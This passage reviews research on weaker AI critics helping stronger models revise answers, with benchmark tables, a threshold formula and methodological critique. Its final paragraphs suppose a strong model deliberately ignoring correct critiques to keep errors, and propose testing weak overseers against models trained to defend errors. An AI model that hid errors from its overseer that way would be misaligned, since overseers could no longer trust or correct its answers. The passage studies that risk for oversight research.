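(1 − p₀)ud − p₀h(1 − d),

which is positive when

d > p₀h / [(1 − p₀)u + p₀h].

This condition does not include how many problems the critic can solve. With h = 0.2, the middling reviser from the earlier table (p₀ = 0.20, u = 0.80) benefits from any critic that is right more than 6% of the time. The strong reviser (p₀ = 0.90, u = 0.95) needs one that is right more than 65% of the time, because it would have fixed most errors anyway and has more correct answers to lose. But if the strong reviser nearly always ignores wrong advice (h = 0.02), the threshold falls to 16%. A weak critic can therefore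 help a strong reviser that is good at telling which criticism to follow.

Models can also be much better at judging answers than at producing them. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on other answers. Across eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement on verdicts stayed between 88% and 96%. These figures don't measure the quality of the explanations behind the verdicts. A critic with little skill could also have a high agreement rate if most of the answers it judged deserved the same verdict.

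A strong reviser may need only a verdict. When Yen and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its code had failed, it solved 17 to 26 percentage points more programming problems in five attempts than in five independent attempts. On specialised questions, the same feedback helped six models by an average of only 1 point. Sonnet could work out why its code had failed, but the missing requirements on the specialised questions were hard to guess. A critic therefore has to provide something the reviser lacks, which a weak critic can't do on some tasks.

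Verdicts from a weaker model can help even without revision. Tang and colleagues used their 14-billion-parameter critic, RefCritic, to discard doubtful solutions from the stronger reasoning model QwQ before a majority vote among 32 samples. This raised the score on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, by 1.5 percentage points (less than half a problem) over an ordinary vote and by 1.1 points over a vote that used QwQ's own verdicts.

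Critic size matters in some settings. In *Prompt Codebooks*, replacing the 8-billion-parameter critic with a 3-billion one lowered the average score by 9.5 points, to below the score with an untrained 8-billion critic. But a critic as large as the reviser can still lower accuracy. *Critique-RL* (2025) built critics and revisers from the same base model. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, critics trained only on example critiques lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 63.4% to 59.5% for the 7-billion one. Critics of the same sizes that were also trained with rewards, first for correct verdicts and then for successful revisions, raised it to 56.7% and 65.8%.

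### Weak critics for strong revisers

Jin and colleagues make the most direct case for weak critics in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. They argue that a weak critic can help just by pointing in a useful direction, for example by suggesting that a condition is missing, because the strong model has the knowledge to do the rest. The critic therefore need not solve the task, find every error or judge the final answer.

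Their first experiments compared answers that a strong model had revised using a weaker model's critiques with new answers the strong model wrote without critiques. For GPQA Diamond and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the strong model was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the critic was a version of Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion. For AIME, the strong model was Qwen3-8B and the critic was Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one answer and the percentage for which at least one of 16 answers was correct.

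| Task | One answer, strong model alone | One answer, with weak critic | 16 answers, strong model alone | 16 answers, with weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51 | 51.99 | 83.84 | 90.40 |
| IFEval | 61.61 | 72.11 | 77.82 | 90.76 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.67 | 75.00 | 86.67 | 90.00 |

With the critic, the AIME score rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, even though the critic solved only 40% of the problems itself. The two competitions have 60 problems in total, so this is a rise from 43 problems to 45, which could easily be chance. With two or four answers, the results with and without the critic were identical.

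Each revised answer also required the strong model to write two answers, the original and the revision, so a fairer comparison sets eight revised answers against 16 fresh ones. In that comparison, the fresh answers did slightly better on AIME (86.7% to 85.0%), but the revised answers did better on GPQA (86.4% to 83.8%) and much better on IFEval (88.1% to 77.8%). The GPQA advantage may partly reflect more varied answers. The questions have four options, so anything that makes the strong model change its answer raises the chance that one of its answers is right.

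Jin and colleagues did not have the strong model revise its answer without a critique. In their closest controls, which tested critique quality, they took a critique of one answer to a problem and reused it for all the other answers to that problem. For the "worst" critique, they used one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, if there was one. On IFEval with 16 answers, revision with the worst critiques reached 88.0%, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement from ordinary critiques. Much of that improvement may therefore come from checking the answer against the instructions a second time. But the worst critiques were still about the right task, so they may also have reminded the reviser of a requirement.

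Revising with the "best" critiques gave 92.4% on GPQA with 16 answers, compared with 90.4% for ordinary critiques. Jin and colleagues think this suggests that a good critique can help with several different answers to the same problem. But they picked critiques after which a wrong answer had become right. A critique that happened to name the correct option would meet that criterion, and reusing it would simply give the reviser the answer.

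Yang and colleagues included a no-critique control, and even their 0.6-billion-parameter critic beat it on all five tasks. The critic's prompt included worked examples, so some of the useful advice may have come from the people who wrote the prompt. Still, Pan and colleagues also found that weaker models' feedback on programming tasks sometimes matched that of stronger ones. Together, these results make it fairly clear that a critic need not be as capable as the reviser.

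Whether weak models can supervise stronger ones is a harder question. Jin and colleagues also used weak critiques for training, teaching the strong model to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given with one. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training, a lasting gain of about one point.

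This training relied on known answers as well as the weak critic, since Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct. An overseer who needs help because the task is too hard to judge couldn't check that. The results for 16 answers have the same problem, because someone without the answer key wouldn't know which of the 16 to trust.

The strong model also decided whether to use each critique. It could ignore those it judged to be wrong, which is why a weak critic could help so often and do so little damage. That is safe only if the strong model is trying to give a correct answer. If it had a reason to keep an error, it could ignore a correct critique just as easily. A closer test of supervision would withhold the answer key from the weak overseer, include strong models trained to defend certain errors, and measure how often the overseer accepts a wrong final answer.
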